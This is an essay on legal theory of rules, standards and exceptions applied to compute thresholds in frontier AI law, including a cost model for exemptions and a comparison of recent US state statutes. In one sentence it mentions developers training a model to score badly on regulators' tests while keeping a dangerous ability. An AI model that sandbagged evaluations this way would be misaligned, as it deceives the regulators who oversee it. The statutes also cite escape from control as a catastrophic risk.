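Postema (1991) replied to Schauer's article in the same journal symposium. In *Positivism, I Presume?*, he agreed with much of the theory but argued that its central distinction fails. Schauer had contrasted presumptive rules with what he called rule-sensitive particularism, in which an official decides each case on all the relevant reasons, including the benefits of following rules, such as predictability. Postema asked how strong a reason must be to overcome a presumptive rule. Great strength can't be enough, because the reasons for following the rule might be stronger still. The official therefore has to compare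 the two sides, just as a rule-sensitive particularist does. The quick peek doesn't separate the two approaches either, since a particularist can also save time by glancing at a case and relying on a rule of thumb. For Postema, a true rule excludes certain reasons from consideration, whereas a presumption only adds weight to one side.

Schauer replied in a footnote that the issue is who sets the weight. Under a presumptive rule, the official has to accept the weight as given and, unlike a particularist, cannot reduce it to nothing when predictability doesn't matter in a particular case. Schauer added that officials who reassess their own role will usually decide they should have more power, so a legal system may have good reason to train them not to reassess it.

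It is hard to tell whether this describes a real difference in how judges think. But legislators can create the difference for an agency by fixing the weight in the statute. If a statute requires "clear and convincing evidence" that a model is harmless, the regulator may not accept less from a company that everybody trusts, and a court can check whether it did.

Postema also distinguished how officials should weigh reasons from which reasons they may consider at all, and complained that Schauer had left the second question open. A purpose-limited exception settles that question by letting officials consider evidence that the danger is absent, but not the model's usefulness or its developer's reputation. Officials may still need a lot of judgement to interpret the evidence, but only to decide whether the danger is absent.

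Postema also criticised Schauer's proposal to punish officials for departures that turn out badly. He argued that fear of punishment has nothing to do with the merits of a case and may corrupt the official's judgement. Requiring applicants to prove their case is a better way to discourage doubtful exceptions, because it gives the official no personal stake in the decision.

In the same symposium, Gavison (1991) took a more practical view in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*. Gavison thought that treating rules as presumptions was an accurate description and good general advice, but lacked much "bite" because most of the work remained to be done. The criticism is fair, because "make exceptions only for strong reasons" gives a regulator no guidance on what counts as strong or who has to prove it.

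### Exceptions that nobody can list

Achmiz wanted lawmakers to write every exception into the rule. Hart thought that this was sometimes impossible and that the rule could bind people anyway. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he wrote. Someone who has promised to visit a friend may break the promise in order to help a person who is dangerously ill. Nobody could list every other emergency that would be a good enough excuse, but people must still keep their promises when there is no emergency.

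Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, tried to show how this could work. The difficulty is to say what comes after "unless". A complete list is impossible, but "unless there is a reason not to" makes the rule empty. Holton's solution is to add a condition called "That's it" to every rule. Applied to the European threshold, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Developers used more than 10^25 operations to train this model.
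2. If developers used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, and that's it, they have the full duties.
3. That's it.
4. Therefore these developers have the full duties.

Line 3 means that no other legal rule, together with the facts, supersedes the rule in line 2. One rule supersedes another if it has all of the other's conditions plus at least one more, and its conclusion is incompatible with the other's. An example of a superseding rule would be "if developers used more than 10^25 operations to train a model and have proved that it is harmless, they do not have the full duties". The condition in line 3 refers to all such rules without listing them. It has content because it can be false. When it is true, the conclusion follows and the official has no choice.

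Common-law judges can create new exceptions to a rule by distinguishing a case from earlier ones. In doing so, they replace the old rule with a new one. If judges may always do this, no rule binds them. Rules about when they may do it don't help if those rules have open-ended exceptions too.

Holton answers that judges hold themselves to more than the written rules. In 1898 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that it would follow its own precedents even when a departure would be more just, and in 1966 it announced that it would sometimes depart from them. Neither announcement could have had any effect unless the judges already respected precedent. Holton compares the announcements to personal resolutions, which make people slower to reconsider without preventing it. It also helps that judges explain their decisions in public. Holton cites psychological research showing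 that people who present themselves to others as behaving in a certain way tend to start behaving that way.

This is less reassuring for an AI regulator that grants its first exemptions with no tradition of restraint, perhaps in confidential letters. Holton also concedes that rules of this kind work badly for reaching decisions, because nobody can check every rule that might supersede them. They are better for justifying a decision afterwards. A developer planning a training run needs to know the answer beforehand, so an open-ended "unless" would serve it poorly. If the only exception a statute allows is one the regulator has granted, the developer can check line 3 by looking for the regulator's decision.

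Writing down one exception can also help exclude others. The saying that the exception proves the rule seems to come from Cicero's defence of Balbus, a man from Gades (now Cádiz) whose Roman citizenship had been challenged. Some of Rome's treaties barred it from granting citizenship to the other party's people. Cicero argued that Rome would not have needed these bans unless it was otherwise free to grant citizenship, and the treaty with Gades contained no ban. A court could similarly infer from a written exception for harmless models that legislators did not intend one for useful models. This inference is not always safe, because legislators sometimes add an exception out of anxiety, for cases the rule would never have covered, as the English judge Lord Kenyon pointed out in 1792.

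### Exceptions that belong in the rule

Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, would not count a purpose-limited exception as a true exception. Finkelstein argued that judges who depart from a rule because it fails to serve its own purpose are admitting that a slightly different rule would have been better, and agreed with Schauer that these judges have changed the rule. Under this account, a true exception arises when a sound rule conflicts with some other principle, and the rule stays as it was. The ambulance is therefore a true exception to the park rule, while the memorial truck shows that the town worded the rule badly.

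In criminal law, the distinction affects who has to prove what. American prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, but a state may make defendants prove an "affirmative defence". Finkelstein objected that legislators could weaken the presumption of innocence just by reclassifying an element as a defence, and wanted a principle to decide which conditions belong in each category. On this view, self-defence should be a defence because killing is the harm that murder law aims to prevent, and a separate principle justifies killing in self-defence. The lack of a driving licence should be an element of the offence because driving is not harmful in itself.

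Training a large model looks more like driving than like killing, so by Finkelstein's reasoning, a law that made it a crime to train a dangerous model should require the state to prove the danger itself, not just that the model crossed a compute threshold. Most frontier AI duties instead require developers to test and report, and regulators in many fields make applicants show that they qualify for relief from such duties. Finkelstein also rejected the idea that defendants should have to prove whatever they know best, since that would include their own intentions. The idea makes more sense for an application to a regulator, because the developer has the model, the training records and the test results, and a failed application doesn't lead to prison.

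If Finkelstein is right that purpose-limited exceptions are signs of a badly worded rule, lawmakers should keep track of them. Thirty exemptions for models between 1 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations would suggest that the threshold was too low, and raising it would be simpler than continuing to decide applications one by one.

### Waivers in American administrative law

The D.C. Circuit had started to turn these ideas into procedure long before it decided the dye case. WAIT was a Chicago radio station licensed to broadcast only in the daytime. AM signals travel much farther at night, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) kept certain frequencies largely clear after dark so that a few powerful stations could reach distant listeners. WAIT asked for a waiver and proposed a directional antenna to limit interference, but the FCC refused.

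In *WAIT Radio v. FCC* (1969), the court sent the case back because the FCC had not adequately explained its refusal to grant an exception. The judges held that an agency may govern by general rules partly because it has a "safety valve" for special circumstances. A rule that is good for the public in general may not be good when applied to someone whose proposal would not undermine the rule's policy. The agency must therefore give a well-supported application a "hard look". But the judges also warned that an applicant "faces a high hurdle even at the starting gate". The applicant must set out specific facts, and the agency may assume that the rule is valid. The FCC reconsidered and refused again with fuller reasons, and the court upheld that refusal in 1972.

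The judges thought that waivers would not necessarily weaken the rule, and that the rule was more likely to be undermined if the agency never considered hardship or fairness. This directly answers the slippery-slope argument, though like that argument it is a prediction about behaviour. It also shows that the FCC's waivers were not strictly limited to the rule's purpose, since hardship to a station is a reason outside that purpose.

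*Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) allowed only narrower exceptions. The Clean Air Act required permits for large new sources of pollution in areas with clean air. The thresholds were 100 tons of a pollutant a year for listed industries and 250 tons for others. Existing plants also needed permits for modifications that increased their emissions, but the EPA had required them only for increases as large as the thresholds for new plants. The D.C. Circuit held that the statute covered any increase. The EPA had implied power to exempt increases so small that regulating them would bring "a gain of trivial or no value", but not to exempt increases merely because it thought the costs of regulating them outweighed real benefits.

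That boundary fits a purpose-limited exception well. A regulator applying it could exempt Pangu Ultra because the extra duties would do almost nothing for safety, but not because they would cost Huawei more than the added safety was worth. The line is not perfectly clean, because deciding that a benefit is trivial requires some idea of what benefits are worth. The court was also describing powers that agencies have when a statute does not mention exceptions. Congress can grant wider powers, or it can be "extraordinarily rigid" and grant none, which is how the same court later read the Delaney Clause.

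In 1980 the EPA carried out the ruling by issuing a list of numbers, including 40 tons a year for sulphur dioxide and 0.6 tons for lead. Plants whose emissions rose by less than these amounts did not have to argue that the increase was trivial. The exception itself now depended on fixed thresholds, so it had their usual advantages and errors.

### Keeping the exception narrow

A legislature that wants to keep an exception limited to the rule's purpose has to name that purpose. If a statute mentions only "safety", officials can still choose which purpose to apply, which is the discretion Schauer warned about. A better provision would list the dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and require the developer to show that each is absent, because a model that cannot attack a network might still be able to help someone make a toxin.

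The applicant should bear the burden of proof. This keeps the threshold from turning into a standard, because the ordinary duties continue unless the applicant produces evidence against them. As in *WAIT Radio*, the application should contain specific facts about the model, so that the regulator can reject a general assurance without a long investigation.

How much proof to require depends on whether it is worse to exempt a dangerous model or to regulate a harmless one. In a hypothetical case, 100 developers apply for an exception, and 20 of their models are dangerous. A lenient test that clears 90 percent of the harmless models and 25 percent of the dangerous ones would exempt 72 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones. A strict test that clears half of the harmless models and 5 percent of the dangerous ones would exempt 40 harmless models and 1 dangerous one. The strict test leaves 32 more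 developers with needless duties but keeps four more dangerous models under the law. If the duties are mainly testing and paperwork, the strict test seems better. But a high standard also makes the exception less useful, because a developer may have to run most of the legally required tests to qualify for an exception from them.

Regulators should publish their reasons when they grant an exemption as well as when they refuse one. In *Northeast Cellular v. FCC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down the FCC's waiver of its financial rules for a mobile-phone licence applicant because the agency had not stated a clear standard that others could use. Published reasons let rivals check whether they were treated equally, and let later officials compare cases, as Sherwin recommended. Some test results would be dangerous to publish, but a regulator can usually disclose which abilities it tested and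 how the model compared with a stated limit.

Finally, an exemption that rests on facts should end when the facts change. When more sensitive tests found residues of DES in beef liver, the drug no longer fitted the Delaney Clause's exception, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 1979. The facts about an AI model can change faster, because developers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. An exemption could therefore lapse on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer makes a major change or new tests reveal a dangerous ability. Expiry works less well for models that anyone can download, because the regulator can reimpose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies.

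## Choosing between them by cost

Schauer argued for strict rules partly by comparing six wrong decisions in a thousand with ten. Legal scholars influenced by economics rely entirely on this kind of comparison. They hold that neither fixed rules nor case-by-case judgement is better in general. Both take officials' time, incur legal fees, burden some harmless activity and fail to prevent some harm. These scholars say legislators should estimate these costs for the activity they want to regulate and choose the form with the lower total.

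### Before or after the act

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two forms by when officials decide what the law requires. They decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas a standard states a general aim and leaves a court or agency to decide what it requires after somebody has acted. Suppose legislators want factories to dispose of chemicals safely. To write a rule, officials have to study each chemical and specify how to handle it. A duty to take "reasonable care" is quicker to write, but every factory then has to work out what care is reasonable for its own chemicals, and a court may have to work it out again after a spill.

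Officials study a problem once to write a rule, but people governed by a standard must study it again in each case, so the choice depends heavily on how often cases arise. If a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, and a standard costs 50 to write and 20 per case to apply, the two cost the same at 50 cases. A rule is far cheaper for a chemical that thousands of factories use, but writing one would probably be a waste of effort for a chemical that a single factory might spill once in a decade. The cases also have to be similar, because studying one chemical helps little if the next spill involves a different one.

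The timing affects behaviour too. People can easily find out what a rule requires, so they are more likely to comply. Under a standard, they may guess wrong or not bother to find out, and the court decides too late to prevent the harm.

Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can be detailed, and a court can apply a standard crudely. The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a simple rule, whereas a full investigation of each model would be a complex standard. If the investigation classified models more accurately, much of the improvement might come from the extra detail rather than from using a standard. Legislators could get some of that improvement with a more complex rule, such as one that combined training compute with test scores and the number of users.

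### The precision of a rule

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) had already applied similar accounting to American agencies. It compares three versions of a rule for retiring airline pilots. The first bars anyone over sixty from flying. The second bars anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. The third consists of tables that combine age, blood pressure, eyesight, hours flown and many other measurements.

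Diver called a rule transparent if its words mean the same to everyone, congruent if its results match its purpose, and accessible if people can apply it without much effort. Improving one usually weakens another. Everybody understands the age limit for pilots, but it grounds healthy ones. The "unreasonable risk" test seems closest to what lawmakers want, but two doctors could interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately and leave little to opinion, but they are hard to use.

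Making an exception to the age limit for especially fit pilots brings back the same difficulty, because somebody has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. Medical tables would be accurate but cumbersome. Anyone drafting an exception for harmless AI models faces a similar choice. "Poses no serious risk" is vague, a maximum score on one public test is clear but may have little to do with danger, and a full set of tests for every danger is slow and expensive.

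Diver sorted the costs of a rule into four groups: getting people to comply, reaching wrong results, writing the rule and applying it. Agencies with many cases worry most about the cost of applying rules, so they tend to prefer exact ones. Of four agencies whose penalties Diver had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent penalty standard. Where mistakes are especially harmful, as with death sentences, Diver expected sensible policymakers to choose flexible or intricate rules.

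That expectation is awkward for compute thresholds, because the main reason to regulate frontier AI is that a mistake could be very harmful. But officials also make mistakes when they apply a vague test. By making a rule more precise, legislators may only replace errors in applying it with errors in the rule itself. A flexible test is better only if applying it produces fewer or less harmful errors than the fixed rule.

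### Pilots and banks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the pilots' age limit in 1959, while conceding that its data did not point to any exact age. Congress had authorised the agency to grant exemptions in the public interest, and several pilots applied. According to Diver, the FAA denied every petition without a hearing, and the courts upheld the denials. Congress later ordered a medical study, and in 1981 the study panel reported that no test could predict a loss of ability well enough to replace age as the criterion. Pilots could ask for an exemption, but nobody had a test the FAA could use to grant one safely.

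By the early 1980s, 500 to 1,000 airline pilots were reaching sixty each year, and their union estimated that training a replacement cost $250,000. Training therefore cost at most $125 million to $250 million a year. The rule probably cost less than that, since some of these pilots were unfit and the others would have retired within a few years anyway. Diver found the costs and benefits hard to weigh but narrowly favoured keeping the rule. Individual hearings would have been expensive, and they would have let some pilots with undetectable problems carry passengers. Healthy pilots eventually got relief in 2007, when Congress raised the age limit to 65.

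The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks in the United States, took the opposite approach. Successive Comptrollers considered broad factors such as a proposed bank's management, its earning prospects and the needs of its community. They received only about 120 applications a year in the 1970s and decided them centrally and informally. Diver thought this justified these vague criteria, because a new bank's prospects depended on too many local conditions for a formula to capture.

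The record gives some reason to doubt this. The Comptroller approved 18 percent of applications in 1967, 66 percent in 1973, 45 percent in 1977 and 88 percent in 1980. Changes in the economy may explain some of these swings, but Diver also described a deliberate shift towards more competition, which had begun well before the Comptroller announced it. Investors might have failed in 1977 and succeeded in 1980 with the same plan. Staff of the Senate Banking Committee found that reviewers inside the office often disagreed, and that vague standards had exposed the process to charges of favouritism. In 1975, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, had urged the banking agencies to define their standards concretely, in line with its general preference for precise rules.

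Diver also observed that agencies tend to write vaguer tests for licences than for prohibitions, because an official who grants a licence has to predict how something complicated will turn out, and because relatively few people apply. An exemption from an AI law is like a licence in both ways, so a legislature could combine an exact threshold with a less exact test for exemptions. AI developers' chances of getting an exemption might then change as much as the banks' chances did.

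The legal scholar Cass Sunstein agreed, in *Problems with Rules* (1995), that nobody can choose between rules and case-by-case decisions without knowing the setting. He stressed that changing circumstances make rules outdated, and that strict rules can lead people to use discretion covertly, as when jurors acquit a guilty defendant to avoid a mandatory sentence. An estimate of a strict rule's costs should therefore include the exceptions that officials will make without admitting it. The FDA's retreat from its finding that two dyes caused cancer may have been such an exception. Sunstein also gave weight to how far legislators can trust the people who would decide individual cases. The less they can trust them, the more attractive even a fairly inaccurate rule becomes.

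### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate how these costs trade off. A compute threshold covers 100 models, of which 80 are harmless and 20 are dangerous, and complying with the law costs $5 million per model. With no exceptions, the developers of the harmless models spend 80 × $5 million = $400 million for nothing. The money spent on the other 20 is not wasted, because the law is meant to cover dangerous models.

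Now suppose that developers may apply for an exception, and all 100 do. Each review costs 1, or 100 in total. The reviewers wrongly refuse exceptions for 10 percent of the harmless models, so 8 developers spend 5 each on needless compliance, or 40 in total.

The reviewers also exempt some of the dangerous models by mistake. Let *b* be the chance that this happens to any one of them, and let *L* be the average loss when it does. *L* is the extra harm to be expected because the model escapes the law's duties, minus the 5 that its developer saves. With 20 dangerous models, the total expected loss is 20*bL*. Exceptions are cheaper than the strict rule only if:

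100 + 40 + 20*bL* < 400

This simplifies to *bL* < 13. If *L* is 200, *b* has to be below 6.5 percent, so reviewers can exempt at most about one dangerous model in 15. If *L* is 2,000, *b* has to be below 0.65 percent, or about one in 154.

Reviewers with an error rate of 3 percent would be good enough at *L* = 200, where the exceptions would cost 260 in total, 140 less than the strict rule. They would not be good enough at *L* = 2,000, where the exceptions would cost 1,340, more than three times as much as the strict rule. The possible loss from exceptions has no upper limit, but the saving could not exceed 260 even if reviewers never exempted a dangerous model, because harmless developers had only 400 to lose under the strict rule.

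The same calculation works for the lenient and strict tests from the previous section. The lenient test, which exempts 72 harmless models and 5 dangerous ones, costs 140 + 5*L*. The strict test, which exempts 40 harmless models and 1 dangerous one, costs 300 + *L*. The lenient test costs least when *L* is below 40, the strict test costs least when *L* is between 40 and 100, and allowing no exceptions costs least when *L* is above 100. Legislators who expect a mistake to do more harm should therefore demand more proof, and should allow no exceptions if no available test is accurate enough.

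### Changing the assumptions

The tolerable error rate depends on who applies and how much a review costs.

| Assumption | Exceptions are cheaper if | Highest tolerable *b* at *L* = 200 | Highest tolerable *b* at *L* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 developers apply | *bL* < 13 | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| Half of each group applies | *bL* < 13 | 6.5% | 0.65% |
| 40 harmless and all 20 dangerous models apply | *bL* < 6 | 3% | 0.3% |
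| All 80 harmless and 5 dangerous models apply | *bL* < 55 | 27.5% | 2.75% |
| All apply, and each review costs 3 | *bL* < 3 | 1.5% | 0.15% |

If half of each group doesn't apply, the most that exceptions can save is halved, but reviewers can still make the same proportion of mistakes before exceptions lose money. The ratio of harmless to dangerous applicants matters much more. With review costs of 1 and a 10 percent rate of wrongful refusal, exceptions save money if *bL* < 3.5*h*/*d* − 1, where *h* and *d* are the numbers of harmless and dangerous applicants. If dangerous applicants outnumber harmless ones by more than 3.5 to one, exceptions lose money even if reviewers approve no dangerous applicants.

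It is hard to predict whether the mix of applicants would lean towards developers of more dangerous models or safer ones. A developer with a dangerous model may have more to gain from an exemption, because its model needs more expensive safeguards. It also knows its model and costs better than the regulator does, and can choose what to emphasise. But it may prefer not to draw the regulator's attention to a model with alarming test results. A statute can influence the mix by requiring applicants to submit all their results and penalising omissions.

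Review costs could also rise well above 1. Diver warned that handling waiver petitions can use many of the same resources as applying a vague standard to everyone. The testing an AI developer needs for its application could have the same effect. If a review costs more than 3.6, including the applicant's own expenses, exceptions cost more than they save at any error rate.

Legislators could instead raise the threshold, which requires no reviewers. A higher threshold saves 5 for each harmless model it releases and adds a cost of *L* for each dangerous one. At *L* = 200, it lowers the total cost only if it releases more than 40 harmless models for each dangerous one. At *L* = 2,000, it would have to release more than 400, and since the example has only 80 harmless models, releasing even one dangerous model would raise the total cost.

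If the 40 models just above the old threshold were all harmless, raising it past them would save 200. Exceptions would then save more only if *bL* were below 3. A higher threshold is therefore the better remedy when the harmless models are mostly near the bottom of the range. Exceptions are more useful when harmless and dangerous models are about the same size, because no threshold can separate them. Which case applies depends on how well compute tracks danger among real models.

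### Costs that are hard to count

A million dollars counts the same in the total whoever pays it. Under the strict rule, each of the 80 developers of harmless models spends $5 million. With exceptions, 72 of them spend nothing on compliance and 8 spend $5 million each because a reviewer made a mistake. The total is much lower, but those 8 have a new grievance, since their competitors with similar models are exempt.

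The error rate *b* may also rise under pressure. A developer gains directly from an exemption, while any harm from a mistaken one is spread over people who do not know that the application exists. Reviewers will therefore hear mostly from developers. If this makes them more lenient, a scheme that began with an error rate of 3 percent could drift past 6.5 percent without anyone deciding to allow it. Finding out how often this happens would require examining the records of actual exemption schemes.

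But reviewers also learn from deciding applications for exceptions. After 30 applications, they might find that a cheap test predicts the result of an expensive one, which would lower the cost of every later review. A regulator that allows no exceptions still learns from developers' required reports, but it has less reason to ask which reports were unnecessary.

Exceptions can also change what developers build. Some might remove a dangerous ability from a model to qualify, a benefit that the sum leaves out. Others might train a model to do badly on the regulator's tests while keeping the ability, which would raise *b*. The example also leaves out dangerous models below the threshold. These cause the same harm whether or not the law allows exceptions, so they do not affect the comparison, but they may matter more than everything the example includes.

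*L* is the hardest figure to estimate. An average works fairly well for harms that happen often enough to measure, but if a small fraction of dangerous models could cause a catastrophe, the average depends almost entirely on a guess about rare events.

### Rules and standards in use

Comparisons of this kind assume that a law keeps the form in which legislators wrote it. Under Schauer's convergence hypothesis, exact and vague laws become more alike over time. He once hoped the hypothesis was false, but in later work he came to regard convergence as a real tendency. *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (Schauer, 2005) examines one half of it, in which people who have to apply a standard turn it into something like a set of rules. The EPA did this when it stopped asking whether an increase in pollution was trivial and used a list of tonnages instead.

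*Rules Against Rulification*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes a limit on this tendency by examining cases in which the US Supreme Court has ordered lower courts to stop converting its standards into rules. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), for example, Florida's highest court had listed records that the police had to produce before a judge could rely on a drug-sniffing dog. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement, because the question was whether all the circumstances together gave the police good reason to search.

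If convergence were complete, the choice between a rule and a standard would affect only the early years of a law. A standard would become cheaper to apply as decisions accumulated, and a rule would become more expensive as exceptions were added. But convergence requires a steady supply of cases, and officials who explain their decisions. The Comptroller handled more than a hundred bank applications a year, yet little precedent developed because Comptrollers gave few reasons for their decisions. A regulator that received ten exemption requests a year and kept its answers confidential would probably produce even less precedent.

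### Few developers and fast change

Kaplow's test gives different answers for different parts of a frontier AI law. It favours standards for developers' duties, because only a few developers have to carry them out and the technology changes quickly. If officials spent two years writing exact instructions for testing a model, a handful of companies would use them, perhaps for only a year or two before they were out of date. These companies can also afford lawyers and engineers to work out what a general duty requires.

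The question of who has the duties comes up far more often. Every company that trains a model needs to know whether the law covers it, including the many far below the threshold. With a compute threshold, nearly all of them can find out at almost no cost. Unlike most rules, the threshold was also cheap to write, because legislators chose one simple number and accepted the errors that came with it. A more accurate rule would have required the expensive research that Kaplow had in mind.

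Having few models to review also weakens the case for exceptions. In the worked example, perfect reviewers save $2.6 million per model. If the invented proportions held for the 33 models that Epoch AI had placed above the European threshold by mid-2025, exceptions could have saved at most about $86 million. The regulator's costs of setting up the system and keeping enough experts on staff between applications would have reduced that saving.

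*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was an early attempt to settle the form of the duties. It contrasts a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which precautions work. The paper recommends that policymakers begin with principles, have regulators closely oversee how developers follow them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Over time the law should probably rely more on rules, at a different pace for different requirements.

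Kaplow's reasoning supports that order. As long as nobody knows which tests matter, a detailed rule is expensive to write and soon needs rewriting. Once regulators have answered the same question many times, they can put the answer in a rule so that nobody has to pay to work it out again. A legislature can follow this advice and still use a fixed threshold to decide which developers the principles apply to.

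The recommendation rests on three stated assumptions: the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, many safety practices are still new, and developers are best placed to improve those practices. The third is the most open to dispute. Developers know their models best, but they also pay for the precautions, so they have a reason to conclude that cheap ones are enough. Close oversight is supposed to correct for this, but it requires experts who can challenge a developer's reasoning. If a legislature adopts the principles without funding those experts, developers will largely decide for themselves what "safe and secure" means, and a crude rule that a small agency can enforce may prevent more harm. A shortage of experts would also weaken a system of exceptions, because reviewers who cannot question a developer's test results will exempt more models that are dangerous.

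## Fixed thresholds in American frontier AI law

American legislators have mostly used an exact threshold to decide which developers a law covers and given those developers fairly general duties, which is the combination Kaplow's reasoning favours. California, New York and Illinois now use the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations to train the model and $500 million in annual revenue for the company. Much of the drafting since 2023 has concerned what to add to the compute threshold.

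### From the executive order to SB 1047

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Executive Order 14110 had a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations and a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A small specialised biology model may still help someone make a pathogen, but a single threshold for every kind of model could miss it. The state laws have no separate threshold for biology models. They apply only to "foundation models", which developers train on broad data for many kinds of task, so they do not cover a narrow biology model, however large it is.

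The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 supplemented the 10^26-operation threshold with an "or" clause covering models of equal performance, to limit under-inclusion. The final version added a $100 million cost floor, to limit over-inclusion. The "or" clause would have caught a 2026 model that used better methods to match a 2024 frontier model with only 3 × 10^25 operations. But it would have made the law harder to apply, because developers would have had to predict performance on benchmarks that the bill didn't name. Because the clause tied the comparison to 2024, it would also have covered more and more models far behind the frontier as methods improved.

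The cost floor had a different weakness, because a model can become cheaper to train without becoming less capable. If the price of computation fell until a run of 2 × 10^26 operations cost $20 million, the floor would exempt the model even if it was dangerous.

The final bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed both compute figures by regulation, but changing the dollar figures would have required a new statute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

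### Three states with the same two lines

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticized broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026).

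The table compares SB 53 with the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
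|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue line | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Duties of all frontier developers | Publish a basic report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Same, but report incidents within 72 hours |
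| Further duties of large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Same as California, plus an annual independent audit; framework and audit duties start in 2028 |
| Who may revise the lines | The legislature; the Department of Technology recommends changes yearly from 2027 | The legislature; an office in the Department of Financial Services recommends changes yearly from 2028 | The legislature; the state emergency agency recommends changes yearly from 2029 |
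| Can a developer apply for an exception? | No | No, but the Act exempts academic research at New York universities and a public research consortium, Empire AI | The provisions on coverage, safety frameworks and incident reports contain none |

All three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three also define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

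The three states also count operations in the same way, adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run. A developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.05 × 10^26, just above the threshold. Heim and Koessler had wanted regulators to count only pre-training. The laws don't spell out whether a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model must add the original developer's operations to its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises such companies to check whether the law reaches them.

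The revenue threshold affects penalties as well as duties. In California and New York, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident. These penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. A start-up above 10^26 operations but below the revenue threshold has legal duties in both states but is not subject to these penalties.

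Officials have less power over the thresholds than SB 1047 would have given them. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. It has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These are close to Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute, so the department is unlikely to recommend a test that depends on a finished model's behaviour unless the evidence against compute is strong. New York's office can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a regulation can generally only clarify a statutory definition. The office might decide whether an abandoned training run counts towards 10^26, but it probably could not replace 10^26 with 10^25.

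### What the owner of a harmless model has to do

Suppose a retailer with $50 billion in revenue uses 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train a shopping assistant that turns out to be weak. If the assistant is general enough to count as a foundation model, the retailer is a large frontier developer in all three states. In California and New York, it cannot apply for an exemption by proving that the model is harmless.

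The retailer may not have to do much, however. Its framework must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it applies precautions "based on the results" of its assessments. If the assessments find no such capabilities, the framework may require few precautions. The retailer still has to write the framework, run the assessments and publish summaries of them. An exception might not have spared it much of this work, since it would need many of the same assessments to qualify. The threshold here works roughly as the first filter Heim and Koessler wanted.

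With a waiver, an official examines the evidence and decides whether the danger is absent. Unusually, the state laws leave this discretion to the developer, who chooses the capability levels that would count as dangerous, runs the tests and interprets the results. California and New York forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require developers to follow their own frameworks, but a developer could satisfy both requirements by honestly following a lenient framework. Illinois will give outside auditors access to unredacted documents and require them to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which is a narrower question than whether its model is safe.

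Developers in California and New York can also replace the state's incident reports with reports under a federal rule, if the state has designated that rule as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois law also directs its agency to designate such rules. This spares developers some duplicate reporting, but it doesn't help the owner of a harmless model, because the federal rule must be about as strict as the state's.

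### What New York gave up

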